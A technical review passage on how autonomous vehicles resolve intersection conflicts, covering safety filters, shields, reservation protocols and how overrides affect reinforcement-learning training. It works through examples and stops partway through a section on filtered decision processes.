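# Conflict resolution mechanisms for autonomous vehicles at intersections: effects on training efficiency and road safety

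## Crossing traffic, learned driving policies and the rules placed over them

A conflict resolution mechanism is a fixed rule or computed check that determines which vehicles may enter an intersection when their paths cross or merge. Engineers add these mechanisms to autonomous vehicles that drive by a learned policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into driving actions. They usually train the policy with reinforcement learning, in which a computer adjusts it by trial and error to earn more reward. A policy trained this way can send two vehicles into the same piece of road at once. The mechanism prevents this by holding one vehicle back, even if the policy would have it proceed.

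The obvious reason to add a conflict resolution mechanism is safety, but researchers also hope it will improve training efficiency, meaning that a policy needs less simulated or real experience to reach a given level of performance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles*, a simulation study of intersections in Colorado Springs, write that their mechanism "significantly boosts training efficiency and road safety". The strength of this claim depends on what counts as a conflict, how the policy learns, and how "safety" is defined.

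### Which movements conflict

At a four-way intersection, traffic from each direction can turn left, go straight or turn right, which makes twelve movements. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Innovative Intersections Fact Sheets* (2024) count 32 points where the paths of these movements meet: 16 where they cross, eight where they merge and eight where they split. Crossing points produce right-angle crashes, which are typically the most severe kind. A roundabout has only eight points, none of them crossing points, and this is a large part of the argument for building roundabouts.

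From here on, "conflict" means a pair of movements whose paths cross or merge, so that vehicles making them at the same time could collide. The definition excludes streams that split, because the only danger there is a rear-end collision.

Wang and colleagues leave out right turns because, in most countries that drive on the right, a right-turning car typically need not wait for a green light and has little effect on the flow. Eight streams remain, a left turn and a straight crossing from each direction, and these form 28 pairs. Eight of the pairs are conflict-free, because each stream can share the intersection only with the opposite stream making the same movement and with the other stream from its own approach. Eastbound traffic going straight, for example, is compatible only with westbound traffic going straight and eastbound traffic turning left. Of the other 20 pairs, 16 cross and four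 merge, as when a left-turning car from the west and a car going straight from the south both leave northward. The list of pairs depends on the traffic rules, and Wang and colleagues also built a version with all twelve movements for places where right turns need control.

### How ordinary traffic control separates them

Traffic lights separate conflicting movements in time. The controller gives each movement, or compatible group of movements, a signal phase, which the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes as a right-of-way interval followed by a yellow interval and a red clearance interval. Teaching notes from the University of Idaho start with a conflict matrix, a table of which phases can run together and which must run one after the other, then split the phases into an east–west group and a north–south group with a barrier between them. The standard American numbering in Oregon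 DOT's *Signal Operation and Operational Approval* has eight phases, one for each left turn and each through movement. This arrangement lets eight pairs of phases run together, the same eight that Wang and colleagues list. A mechanism built on their list therefore uses the traffic engineer's existing table of which movements can safely share an intersection, but without the fixed cycle.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gives drivers rules for deciding among themselves who goes first at an unsignalized intersection, one without working traffic lights. The first vehicle to stop goes first. If two arrive together, the one on the right goes first. If two face each other and one is turning left, the one going straight goes first. A driver who is unsure should give way regardless. Where there are no signs, the model traffic code summarised in *Selection of Appropriate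 Control*, a guide from the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), adds that an approaching driver must yield to anyone already in the intersection.

All of this works only to the extent that drivers comply. FHWA's *About Intersection Safety* lists 4,204 deaths at signalized intersections in 2022, including 1,272 that involved someone running a red light.

About half of the vehicles in American crashes (5.46 million of 10.9 million) are in crashes at or related to intersections, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, published in August 2025. Among vehicles in fatal crashes, the share is 30%. The share of crashes, rather than vehicles, is probably somewhat lower than half, because crashes at intersections are more likely to involve several vehicles. FHWA attributes roughly a quarter of traffic deaths and half of injuries to intersections. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle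 Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports 6.18 million police-reported crashes and 39,254 deaths that year.

A rule about who enters first can't prevent every intersection-related crash, because these also include cars hitting the back of a waiting queue. Among all crashes in 2023, both at and away from intersections, 23% were angle collisions, the kind that crossing paths produce, and 28% were rear-end collisions.

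### One car learning to choose Stop or Go

A car approaching an intersection with no traffic lights must decide every fraction of a second whether to stop or go. Training the car requires a way to score each decision.

In the design of Wang and colleagues, a vehicle starts observing 30 metres before the intersection. Its observation consists of 97 numbers: its distance to the entrance, the queue length and average waiting time for each of the eight streams, and an occupancy map that divides each stream's path through the intersection into ten segments and marks each as occupied or free. The action is Stop or Go. After each action the simulator returns a reward, for example a small gain for traffic that moves and a loss for a conflict. An episode is one run of the simulation from start to finish, after which the simulator resets and the car tries again, usually thousands of times. The policy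 is the function from the 97 numbers to the action, and training changes only the policy.

Wang and colleagues do this by training a value network. For an observation *o* and an action *a* it estimates *q(o, a)*, the total reward the car can expect from then on, with later rewards discounted. The car takes whichever action has the higher estimate. Training consists of shrinking the squared error

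$$\left(r + \gamma\, q(o', a^{*}) - q(o, a)\right)^2$$

where *r* is the reward just received, *o′* the next observation, *a\** the action that looks best there, and *γ* a discount factor. In words, the estimate for Go should equal the reward that Go brought plus the estimated worth of the situation it led to. (A periodically updated copy of the network supplies the value of the next situation, which keeps the target from shifting at every step.)

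The error in that formula is meaningful even if the current policy did not choose *a*. The action could come from an older version of the policy, a random experiment or a rule that overrode the policy. Methods with this property are off-policy, and they can store experience and reuse it many times. On-policy methods update the policy only from actions that the current policy chose and then discard the experience, so they usually need more of it. The distinction is harder to apply when a mechanism changes a Go into a Stop, because the car then carries out an action that its policy did not choose, and someone has to decide which of the two actions to record for training.

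Car A will usually drive in mixed traffic, which combines human-driven and computer-controlled vehicles. In studies of mixed traffic, a robot vehicle is one whose decision to enter the intersection comes from the learned policy, and the penetration rate is the share of robot vehicles in the traffic. A robot vehicle that stops at the entrance also holds back the human drivers queuing behind it, so a minority of vehicles can regulate the rest. In the Colorado Springs design, only robot vehicles broadcast their waiting times and queue positions, so the policy underestimates the queues when the penetration rate is low.

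### Why a penalty is not enough

The simplest way to discourage conflicts is to subtract reward whenever one occurs. This reduces the number of conflicts but cannot eliminate them.

Suppose entering at once earns 2 points more than waiting, a conflict subtracts 20, and in some situation Go leads to a conflict with probability *p*. On average, Go then earns 2 − 20*p* points more than Stop, so a perfectly trained policy will choose it whenever *p* is below 10%. If the penalty is a hundred times larger, the threshold falls to 0.1%, which still allows up to ten conflicts a day at an intersection handling 10,000 vehicles daily. Only an infinite penalty would bring the threshold to zero, but car A would then wait at the entrance for as long as there was any chance of another vehicle appearing.

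*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey and benchmark, describes other problems that arise when training is not perfect. The car can try any action during training, so it learns that conflicts are bad by having them, mostly early on. Whoever writes the reward may overlook something that the policy then exploits. Trained policies perform poorly in situations unlike those they trained on. A policy can also learn to be safe without doing its task, for example by never entering the intersection.

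Unlike every stronger method, the penalty needs no model of how cars and intersections behave. This advantage explains why most research on safe reinforcement learning still treats safety as a penalty.

### Where a mechanism can sit

Suppose there are now two cars, A heading east and B heading north, both going straight. Each travels at 10 metres per second and is 30 metres from the patch of road where their paths cross. At that speed, a car takes one second to clear the patch. For simplicity, Go means holding speed and Stop means braking evenly to a halt at the edge of the patch, which requires a deceleration of about 1.7 metres per second squared (speed squared divided by twice the distance). If the policy in each car outputs Go and nothing intervenes, the cars meet at the patch three seconds later.

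**A central manager** is a computer at the intersection that grants time slots, or reservations. B's request arrives first, so the manager books the patch for B from second 3 to second 4 and offers A a slot that begins at second 4. A brakes gently, at 1.25 metres per second squared, and enters the patch as B leaves it. This arrangement wastes the least time of all, but Wang and colleagues point out that such systems commonly need central control of every vehicle, which is unavailable while people drive some of them.

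A priority rule needs no computer at the intersection, because each car applies the rule itself. If A and B arrive together and B comes from A's right, B goes and A stops. The rule can fail when the cars' data differ. For example, if a sensor error causes A to record that it arrived well before B, while B records that they arrived together, each car calculates that it has priority.

**A mask** works inside car A. Before the policy chooses, the mask removes every action that a check cannot confirm as safe. Because B is due in the patch, it removes Go, and the policy picks the best remaining action, Stop.

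**Replacement** happens after the policy has chosen an action. If the policy outputs Go and the check rejects it, the brakes receive Stop instead. Krasowski and colleagues find two versions in the literature. One picks a random action from the safe ones, and the other hands over to a fixed failsafe controller. When there is no time to work out the full set of safe actions, only the failsafe is practical. With two actions to choose from, masking and replacement move car A in the same way, but the training algorithm receives different information.

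**A projection** also acts after the policy has chosen, but it replaces the chosen action with the nearest safe one. This requires a measure of distance between actions, which barely applies to Stop and Go, so in this example the policy chooses a constant acceleration instead, and it chooses zero. If B holds its speed, A is safe if it brakes at 1.25 or more, or if it accelerates at 2.2 or more, which gets it clear of the patch before B arrives. The safe value nearest to zero is braking at 1.25. If the policy had chosen an acceleration of 1, the nearest safe value would have been 2.2, and the projection would have sent A through ahead of B, which is safe as long as B holds its speed.

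Masks, replacements and projections are all safety filters, which check each proposed action and replace or exclude it if it could lead to a forbidden state. A shield is a safety filter computed in advance from a formal specification. Krasowski and colleagues describe the check as a function that returns 1 if an action in a given state is verified safe and 0 otherwise. The function may reject safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one. A permissive filter rejects few safe actions.

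The example also shows a weakness in filters that consider one car at a time. If B runs the same projection and assumes that A will hold its speed, B also brakes at 1.25, and both cars reach the patch at second 4. If the check repeats every fraction of a second, it can slow both cars to a standstill. A filter enforces an order of entry, but a manager or a priority rule has to set that order. Working systems tend to combine a filter with one of these.

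**Emergency braking** operates beneath all the other mechanisms, regardless of whose turn it is to cross. With hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car at this speed stops in a little over 6 metres, so braking need not begin until the last second of the approach. In the Colorado Springs simulations, each robot vehicle has a built-in collision avoidance function that overrides the policy's acceleration command. In the two-car example, emergency braking stops A and B before they collide, but both still have to cross the same patch of road.

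### Three different safety claims

That last outcome shows why the word "safety" needs care. Both policies chose Go, so their decisions conflicted, but no collision occurred. The outcome would be a failure in a study that counts conflicting decisions, but not in one that counts only collisions.

A claim of fewer conflicting decisions may refer to the decisions the policies propose or to those the mechanism lets through, and the two can differ greatly. A replacement filter can cut the conflicting decisions in its output to zero while the network still proposes Go as often as before. Removing the filter then brings back the old behaviour.

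Collisions depend on more than the order in which vehicles enter the intersection. If emergency braking is active in the simulator, collisions may be rare with or without a conflict resolution mechanism, so their absence is weak evidence that the mechanism works. Collisions can also happen when no decisions conflict. For example, a car can obey the mechanism and stop, and a human driver following too closely can run into it. In mixed traffic, the mechanism controls only the robot vehicles, so a human driver can also enter out of turn even when every computed decision is correct.

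A proof of no collision is stronger than either count because it covers situations that nobody has tested, but it holds only for a model of the system. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to cover everything the real system can do that matters for safety, including the uncertainties. For car A, that means bounds on how hard B may accelerate, how late a message may arrive and how slippery the road may be. Where nobody can set such firm limits, some methods offer a weaker guarantee, a bound on the probability of an unsafe action. Researchers often also narrow the specification to what they call legal or passive safety, which does not count an unavoidable crash caused by somebody else as a violation, so a car proved safe in this sense can still be hit.

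## What can be proved about avoiding collisions

A proof that cars will not collide starts from assumptions about how the cars can move and how their drivers, human or automated, will behave. The more of the traffic a mechanism controls, the less the proof has to assume about drivers' intentions. The easiest case is an intersection where every vehicle obeys the mechanism.

### Booking space in advance

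The best-known mechanism for that case is the reservation system, which Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin proposed in *Multiagent Traffic Management* and detailed in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008). The protocol has four steps.

1. An approaching car sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
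2. The central manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's passage. At each time step it notes which tiles the car would cover.
3. If another car already holds one of those tiles at that moment, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation, which also fixes how the car may accelerate on the way through.
4. A car without a confirmation may not enter. It slows down and asks again.

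In the two-car example, A's simulated passage covers tiles that B has already booked, so A's request is rejected and A has to ask for a later slot.

Two cars cannot collide if no tile is assigned to both at once and each car occupies only the tiles it booked, at the times it booked them. The manager ensures the first condition by never assigning a tile to two cars for the same time. The second is harder to meet because cars arrive slightly early or late and their sensors are slightly wrong, so Dresner and Stone add buffers. A large fixed margin around each car would make cars on parallel paths block each other, so they use a time buffer, which allows for the car being early or late by a set amount. This margin lies along the direction of travel and grows with speed. A buffer of a fifth of a second covers 2 metres at 10 metres per second and 5 metres at 25. A small fixed margin covers sideways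 errors. Tiles at the edge of the grid get a longer time buffer because a fast car leaving the intersection may come up behind one that has just turned and is moving slowly. Dresner and Stone present safety as a property of this design and test it in simulation, but they do not state a theorem.

Lost messages cause only delays, because a car acts on a reservation only after receiving the confirmation. Once the manager sends a confirmation, it does not give those tiles to any other car, even if the message is lost.

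Human drivers cannot send requests, so in a version for mixed traffic the manager also runs ordinary traffic lights. It assumes that "there is a human-driven vehicle anywhere one could be" and blocks every tile that a car from a green lane might use. Automated cars can still cross on red if they hold a reservation. The safety argument in this version depends on people obeying the lights, and FHWA's count of red-light deaths shows that they don't always do so.

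*LIDSA* (2026) lists later systems that let vehicles negotiate slots among themselves or add formal guarantees to the manager's assignments. LIDSA itself assigns right of way based on each vehicle's intent instead of using slots, and applies a rule-based safety check to the result.

### Overriding only when necessary

A reservation system decides every entry to the intersection, whereas the supervisors that Alessandro Colombo, Domitilla Del Vecchio and their collaborators design override drivers only when free driving is about to make a collision unavoidable. In *Semi-autonomous Intersection Collision Avoidance through Job-shop Scheduling*, Ahn and Del Vecchio (2016) describe a version that checks at every time step whether more than one vehicle will be near a conflict point at the same time, and takes over if so.

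A least restrictive supervisor intervenes only when the next step could take the traffic out of the maximal controlled invariant set. This set contains every arrangement of cars, with their positions and speeds, from which some combination of accelerating and braking avoids collisions for ever.

Checking whether the traffic is inside the set is a scheduling problem, in which the patch of road is a machine that handles one job at a time and each car is a job. A car's window for entering the patch runs from its arrival time under full acceleration to its arrival time under full braking. If the car can stop before the patch, the window has no end. The traffic is still safe if the cars can be ordered so that each enters within its window, after the previous car has cleared the patch.

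Suppose cars A and B approach the patch at 10 metres per second, both equally far from it. Each can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at up to 4, so it needs at least 12.5 metres to stop. At 13 metres, either car can stop. At 12 metres neither can, but a schedule still exists: if A accelerates, it clears the patch after 1.86 seconds, and if B brakes hard, it arrives after 2 seconds. At 11 metres, a collision is unavoidable, because A needs 1.78 seconds to clear the patch and B arrives within 1.63 seconds even if it brakes hard.

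A rule that applied to each car separately would have to trigger braking at 12.5 metres. The supervisor can brake almost a metre later because it controls both cars, but this works only if both respond.

With two cars there are two orders to check, and with ten there are about 3.6 million. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case without the computing time potentially growing extremely fast as cars are added. Practical supervisors therefore use cautious approximations. For example, if the scheduler rounds every car's crossing time up to the same value, the problem can be solved quickly, but the supervisor makes some unnecessary overrides. Intersections with several conflict points lead to job-shop scheduling, in which each job has to visit several machines in a fixed order. There, the supervisor can calculate a cautious bound and override whenever the bound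 does not rule out a collision. It can still be possible to prove that such a supervisor prevents collisions and is non-blocking, meaning that it always has a safe command to give.

*Supervisory Control for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles* (Ahn, Colombo and Del Vecchio) extends the method to traffic in which some vehicles take no commands. The schedule then includes idle time, during which the supervisor keeps other vehicles out of the intersection so that an uncontrolled vehicle can cross. The idle time can be much longer than the crossing itself. Suppose B is uncontrolled, is 30 metres from the patch, and will hold an unknown speed between 8 and 12 metres per second. The supervisor has to keep other vehicles out of the patch from second 2.5 to second 5, although B takes only about one second to cross it.

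### A bound on the average wait

None of this limits how long a car may have to wait. David Miculescu and Sertac Karaman obtained such a limit with a polling policy, an idea from queueing theory in which a single server visits several queues in turn.

When a car enters the control region, a coordinator puts it in the queue for its lane and gives it an arrival time. The policy might serve one direction until its queue is empty and then switch to the crossing direction. Each car adjusts its speed on the approach so that it reaches the intersection on time and at full speed. This saves a good deal of capacity, because a car accelerating from a standstill at 2 metres per second squared needs 3.2 seconds to clear the patch in the example, while a car already moving at 10 metres per second needs only one second.

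Miculescu and Karaman prove that no two vehicles collide if every car follows its calculated trajectory exactly and the control region is long enough for cars to slow down and regain speed. They derive an upper bound on the expected wait by also assuming a statistical model of how cars arrive. No such bound can exist if cars arrive faster than the intersection can serve them.

*Intelligent Autonomous Intersection Management* (2022) keeps a polling coordinator but uses learned policies to bring each car to the intersection at its scheduled time. The schedule still contains no conflicts, but the safety proof assumes that cars always arrive on time, and a learned policy that nearly always achieves this does not meet that assumption. Restoring the proof would require either a guaranteed limit on how early or late a car can be, which the scheduler could allow for with a buffer, or a safety filter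 on each car.

### A game against the surroundings

An automated car on public roads usually controls only itself, so to guarantee safety it can treat everything else as an opponent. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) construct shields this way in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

The construction starts with a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For car A, the specification might be that A and B are never in the patch at the same time. Any violation of a safety specification can be detected after a finite time, so a simple machine with an error state can monitor it.

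The next step is to build an abstraction, a finite and simplified model of the surroundings. It might divide the road into 2-metre cells and allow B to speed up or slow down within limits. The abstraction needs no probabilities and can omit anything irrelevant to the specification, but it must include every relevant behaviour that is possible in the real surroundings.

The specification and the abstraction define a game. In each round, the surroundings determine what A observes, and then A chooses an action. A loses if play reaches the error state. To solve the game, an algorithm starts with all the non-error states and deletes every state in which some move by the surroundings leaves A no action that keeps it in the set. Deletions can make other states unsafe, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region, from which A can avoid the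 error forever, whatever the surroundings do.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank. The inflow can reach 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and once the valve opens it has to stay open for three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could then fill it. This limit comes from looking ahead, as when a car must brake well before it reaches the patch, and was not written into the specification.

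A preemptive shield masks all actions except those that keep the game inside the winning region. A post-posed shield replaces unsafe actions after the policy chooses them, so it can be added to a finished policy that was trained without it. The policy can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then passes on the highest-ranked safe one. The next section covers how each form affects the convergence of learning.

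The shield is correct because play starts in the winning region, every permitted action keeps it there, and at least one such action always exists. To prove minimum interference, Alshiekh and colleagues take any action that the shield blocks and construct an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, but in which the action carries some risk of a violation that no later choice can remove. Any shield that is correct in every environment consistent with the abstraction and observations must therefore block that action too.

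Both results depend on the abstraction. A coarse abstraction makes the shield block more actions, because it allows B to do things that no real car can do. An abstraction that excludes something the surroundings can do is more dangerous, because if they do it, the game's rules count that as a win for A, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on.

### A stopping distance that does not fit

For a single car that must not cross a line, we can find the winning region without an algorithm. A car with speed *v* and braking deceleration *b* must be at least *v*²/2*b* from the line. At 13.4 metres per second (about 30 miles per hour) and a deceleration of 4.5 metres per second squared, that distance is 20 metres.

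A control zone of 30 metres, the length that Wang and colleagues use, can be too short if the car makes one decision a second. The car covers 13.4 metres between decisions, so if it enters the zone just after one, it has only 16.6 metres left at the next. If it then brakes at 4.5 metres per second squared, it crosses the line at 5.5 metres per second, or about 12 miles per hour. With decisions at fixed clock times and cars arriving at random, a quarter of them brake too late to stop before the line.

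The rest have only one chance to stop. A car that makes its first decision at 25 metres can stop then, but if it chooses Go, it will be 11.6 metres away at its next decision, which is too close to stop. A shield would therefore have to block Go at the first decision unless it could already confirm a safe passage.

Any of these changes would solve the problem: extending the zone to 33.4 metres, having the car decide every 0.75 seconds, or limiting its speed on entering the zone to 12.5 metres per second. Emergency braking at 8 metres per second squared would also stop the car in time, since it needs only 11.2 metres, but the safety guarantee would then depend on the emergency brake.

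### Old observations and unknown probabilities

Delay uses up the same distance, because if A's information about B is half a second old, the shield has to allow for everything B could have done since. *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology (Cano Córdoba, 2025), builds this delay into the game. The shield starts from an old state and the actions A has chosen since, computes every state the traffic might now be in, and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them.

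Cano Córdoba tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, with two cars approaching an intersection without traffic lights. The model records each car's distance to the crossing in steps of 2 metres and its speed in steps of 1 metre per second, giving over a million combinations. Car A used the simulator's standard driving program, modified to be more reckless. The tested delays were 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds. The shield intervened earlier as the delay grew. With no delay, it braked continuously until the danger was over. At longer delays, it tended to switch on and off because it acted on worst-case assumptions that then proved wrong. No collisions occurred in any tested scenario. Computing the shield took 1.5 seconds for zero delay and 167 seconds for the longest delay.

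In a simpler experiment in the thesis, a simulated robot collects treasure in a grid while avoiding a child. Increasing the delay from zero to three steps raised interventions by a preemptive shield from 117 to 182 per 2,000 steps and cut the treasure collected from 50 to 30.

The driving test also shows how much a proof's model can differ from real driving. The thesis defines an unsafe state as one where both cars are equally far from the crossing. As written, this forbids harmless states in which both cars are still 80 metres away, and it permits states in which their distances differ by 2 metres, although real cars could touch. Cano Córdoba also reports that, because of rounding in the model, the system occasionally entered states for which the shield had no strategy. The proof did not cover these cases, although nothing went wrong in them.

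This kind of shield assumes firm limits on what its surroundings can do. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) argue in *RECREG* that classical shields are therefore reasonable only for known environments or simple specifications. Two cars on crossing paths arguably meet that condition, but a busy junction with cyclists and parked vans probably doesn't. The alternative is to accept a small probability of failure.

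One common type of probabilistic shield compares the best chance of staying safe after an action with the best chance available from the current state, and blocks the action if the ratio is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, waiting is perfectly safe, and edging forward has a 10% chance of causing a crash and otherwise leaves the car where it was. The shield permits edging forward, because the car would have a 90% chance of staying safe if it waited from then on. The shield permits the same action at every later decision, and after 20 attempts the chance of a crash is 88%. Cano Córdoba proves in general that such local checks give no useful limit on the total risk.

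Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) handle this in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by giving the shield a total permitted probability of a violation, part of which is used up by every risky choice. They also don't assume the true probabilities are known. They estimate each one from samples as an interval and assume the worst values within the intervals. If the intervals contain the true values, every policy the shield allows meets the safety target. The shield reduces reward only slightly compared with the best safe policy, and the gap shrinks as more data narrows the intervals.

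The tests used media streaming, a grid world and Pacman, and the intervals had an overall confidence level of 95%. The robust shields met their safety targets, while shields that treated the estimates as exact often missed theirs when there were few samples. With very little data, though, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could meet the target.

No amount of sampling can show that a type of behaviour never occurs. Even if 1,000 drivers in a row obey a stop sign, the 95% confidence interval still includes violation rates of up to 0.37%, or 37 violations a day at an intersection with 10,000 vehicles a day. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that they know which events are possible or that every possible event has at least a known minimum probability.

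### Keeping a way out

The hardest computation for a shield is done in advance, but a car can also check its plans while driving, using reachable sets. For each moment over the next few seconds, it calculates every position that each other vehicle could reach within fixed limits on speed and acceleration. It adopts a new plan only if it also has a fail-safe plan, usually a stop in a safe place, that stays clear of all those positions. If it cannot find a new fail-safe plan in time, it carries out the one it already has. Safety follows by induction, because the car starts with a fail-safe plan and keeps it until it has another.

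In the original example, with both cars 30 metres away, B could reach the patch in 2.4 seconds by accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. A would need 3.1 seconds to clear the patch even at full acceleration, so A going first is not provably safe. But A does not have to brake yet. It needs 12.5 metres to stop when braking at 4 metres per second squared, so it can keep its speed until its distance from the patch is 12.5 metres plus whatever it travels before the next check. By then B may have passed or stopped.

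If B only slows down, however, the reachable sets still include B accelerating again, and A may wait a long time. Most versions therefore assume that others obey the main traffic rules. If B faces a stop sign, A can assume that B will stop there and can cross first. This is the legal safety mentioned earlier, and it does not guarantee that A will avoid a collision if B ignores the sign. A needs a similar assumption about vehicles it cannot see. A careful planner adds an imaginary car at the edge of every blind spot, travelling at the highest plausible speed.

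Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, replaces the calculation of reachable sets with formulas. It gives a car a response time *ρ*, during which the car might still accelerate at *a*, after which it brakes at *b* or harder. The distance it needs to stop from speed *v* is then

$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

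A car travelling at 10 m/s needs 20.4 metres to stop if it accelerates at 2 m/s² during a half-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s². It would need 12.5 metres if it could brake at once. The gap it needs behind another car is its own stopping distance minus the distance the car ahead would travel while braking as hard as possible.

At an intersection, the car without priority must keep enough distance to stop before the crossing. The car with priority may proceed, but under RSS right of way is given, not taken. If another vehicle enters wrongly, the car with priority must still avoid the collision if it can do so without causing another. If every vehicle follows these rules, none collide. A vehicle that follows them when others don't can still be in a crash, but never one for which it is responsible under RSS. The value of this second result depends on whether one agrees with how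 blame is assigned under RSS, which is partly a legal question.

People choose all the values in the formula. If they set the braking rate *b* too high for a wet road, the car can crash even though the proof is valid. A value low enough for ice will make the car hesitate at every junction, even when the road is dry.

### What every proof takes for granted

All these results need some version of the following assumptions.

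- **Sensing.** The mechanism knows where the relevant vehicles are and how fast they are moving, to within a known error and delay. A vehicle that no sensor detects is outside the proof, unless the planner assumed one might be there.
- **Braking.** Each controlled car can slow down at the promised rate. In the 30-metre zone, a car at 13.4 metres per second that manages only 3 metres per second squared instead of 4.5 needs 29.9 metres to stop, which is practically the whole zone.
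- **Messages.** Cars that coordinate need to receive messages within a known time or, as in the reservation protocol, do something safe when none arrives. A shield or RSS can do without messages, but then it has to infer everything from its sensors.
- **Other drivers.** They obey the mechanism, obey the traffic rules, or at least stay within physical limits. The weaker the assumption, the longer the car has to wait.

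To see what happens when an assumption fails badly, Dresner and Stone simulated one car stopping dead inside a busy intersection of automated vehicles and counted the cars that crashed over the next minute. If the manager did not react, an average of 28 cars crashed with three lanes in each direction, and 91 with six. Inside the intersection, the cars ignored their own sensors, because the manager plans passages so close that they look like imminent collisions.

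If the manager stopped granting reservations as soon as the first car crashed, the averages fell to 2.6 and 3.2. If it also broadcast an emergency message that every car received, they fell to 1.4 and 1.8, counting the car that had broken down. Unlike a lost request, a lost emergency message can therefore lead to a collision. The figures also depend on the manager detecting the breakdown immediately. When detection took five seconds, the outcome was about as bad as if no car had received the broadcast.

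### Staying safe without getting through

A car that never enters the intersection satisfies every safety specification in this section. Showing that cars eventually cross takes a separate proof of liveness, which is computer scientists' term for a guarantee that something good will eventually happen.

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues enforce only safety specifications. A shield provably always leaves at least one action available, but that action may always be Stop, so the proof does not guarantee that a waiting car will ever move. Two cars with such shields can hold each other up indefinitely, because each shield blocks any move that would be unsafe if the other car also moved. A non-blocking supervisor has a similar limitation. It always has a safe command available, but that command may be to stay in place.

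Dresner and Stone wanted every car to get across eventually, but traffic could get stuck in their early simulations. In one version, the whole intersection was a single tile and cars could not accelerate inside it. A car that had slowed down while waiting therefore crossed slowly and held the tile for longer, which forced the next car to slow down even more. In heavy traffic this continued until nothing moved. Using smaller tiles and letting cars accelerate solved that problem. In another case, cars further back in a queue booked the space that the car at the front needed, and could do so repeatedly. Dresner and Stone therefore used each car's request to estimate its distance from the intersection, and favoured the nearest. This makes such blockages much less likely, but they acknowledge that it doesn't rule them out.

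Miculescu and Karaman's bound on the expected wait is the strongest guarantee among these methods that cars will get through the intersection. The bound limits only the average wait, so an individual car can wait longer, and it holds only if every vehicle follows the coordinator's schedule.

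## What theory says about learning under an override

An override is any mechanism that changes an action after the policy has chosen it, or removes actions before the policy chooses. A safety filter can keep a car safe even if its policy has learned nothing. Whether the policy can learn to drive well under an override, and how long that takes, are separate questions.

### Why rare crashes are hard to learn from

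One argument for an override is that it removes crashes from the learning problem. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) analyze what happens when a policy has to learn from crashes.

They consider a car whose return, the total reward for an episode, lies between −1 and 1 unless it crashes, in which case the return is −*r*. If the car crashes in a fraction *p* of episodes, the crashes lower its average return by *pr*. As with the earlier penalty for conflicts, a reckless policy can still come out ahead if this loss is small, so *r* must be at least of the order of 1/*p*, and preferably much larger. But the variance of the return *R*, which measures how widely it scatters from one episode to the next, grows with the square of the penalty:

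$$\operatorname{Var}(R) \ge pr^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2$$

With *r* = 1/*p*, the first term is 1/*p* and the second is less than 4, so for rare crashes the variance is at least roughly 1/*p*.

| | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest useful penalty | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Variance of the return | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Standard deviation of the return | about 32 | about 1,000 |
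| Average number of episodes per crash | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Episodes needed to estimate the average return with a standard error of 0.1 | about 100,000 | about 100 million |

The last row is for a single policy, and training changes the policy many times. With a smaller sample, the reckless policy can look better than a careful one. If *p* = 0.001, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 episodes contain no crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a crash probability of around one in a billion.

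A common way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the return the car would normally get, so that training responds only to the difference. This doesn't solve the problem, because the baseline has to be estimated from the same rare and enormous penalties.

The argument applies more to the end of training than to the beginning. A new policy may crash in one in ten episodes, so a few dozen episodes are enough to show that something is wrong. A simulator can also start episodes in dangerous positions, which makes crashes more common than on the road. Neither helps much to confirm that a nearly finished policy crashes once in a million episodes rather than twice.

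Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that hard safety constraints should be kept outside the learned part of the system. In their design, the policy learns only "Desires": a target speed, a position in the lane, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle or go ahead of it. A non-learned planner then looks for the trajectory that best fits these desires without breaking the safety constraints. If the constraints rule out crashes, the return stays between −1 and 1, so its variance is at most 1. About 100 episodes then give the same precision that required 100,000 or 100 million episodes in the table.

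This argument concerns sampling error and does not include measurements of training time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried the design on a difficult merge, but they used proprietary software, did not compare it with other methods, and call the result a demonstration. The variance of the training signal also grows with the number of decisions in an episode, about 250 in their merge, and a safety constraint does not prevent this growth.

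### The filtered decision process

Theorists usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. The process consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, treat the filter as part of this process. Let *φ*(*s*, *a*) be the action that the car carries out when the policy chooses *a* in state *s*. The policy then learns in a filtered decision process, with these probabilities and rewards:

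$$P_\phi(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a))$$

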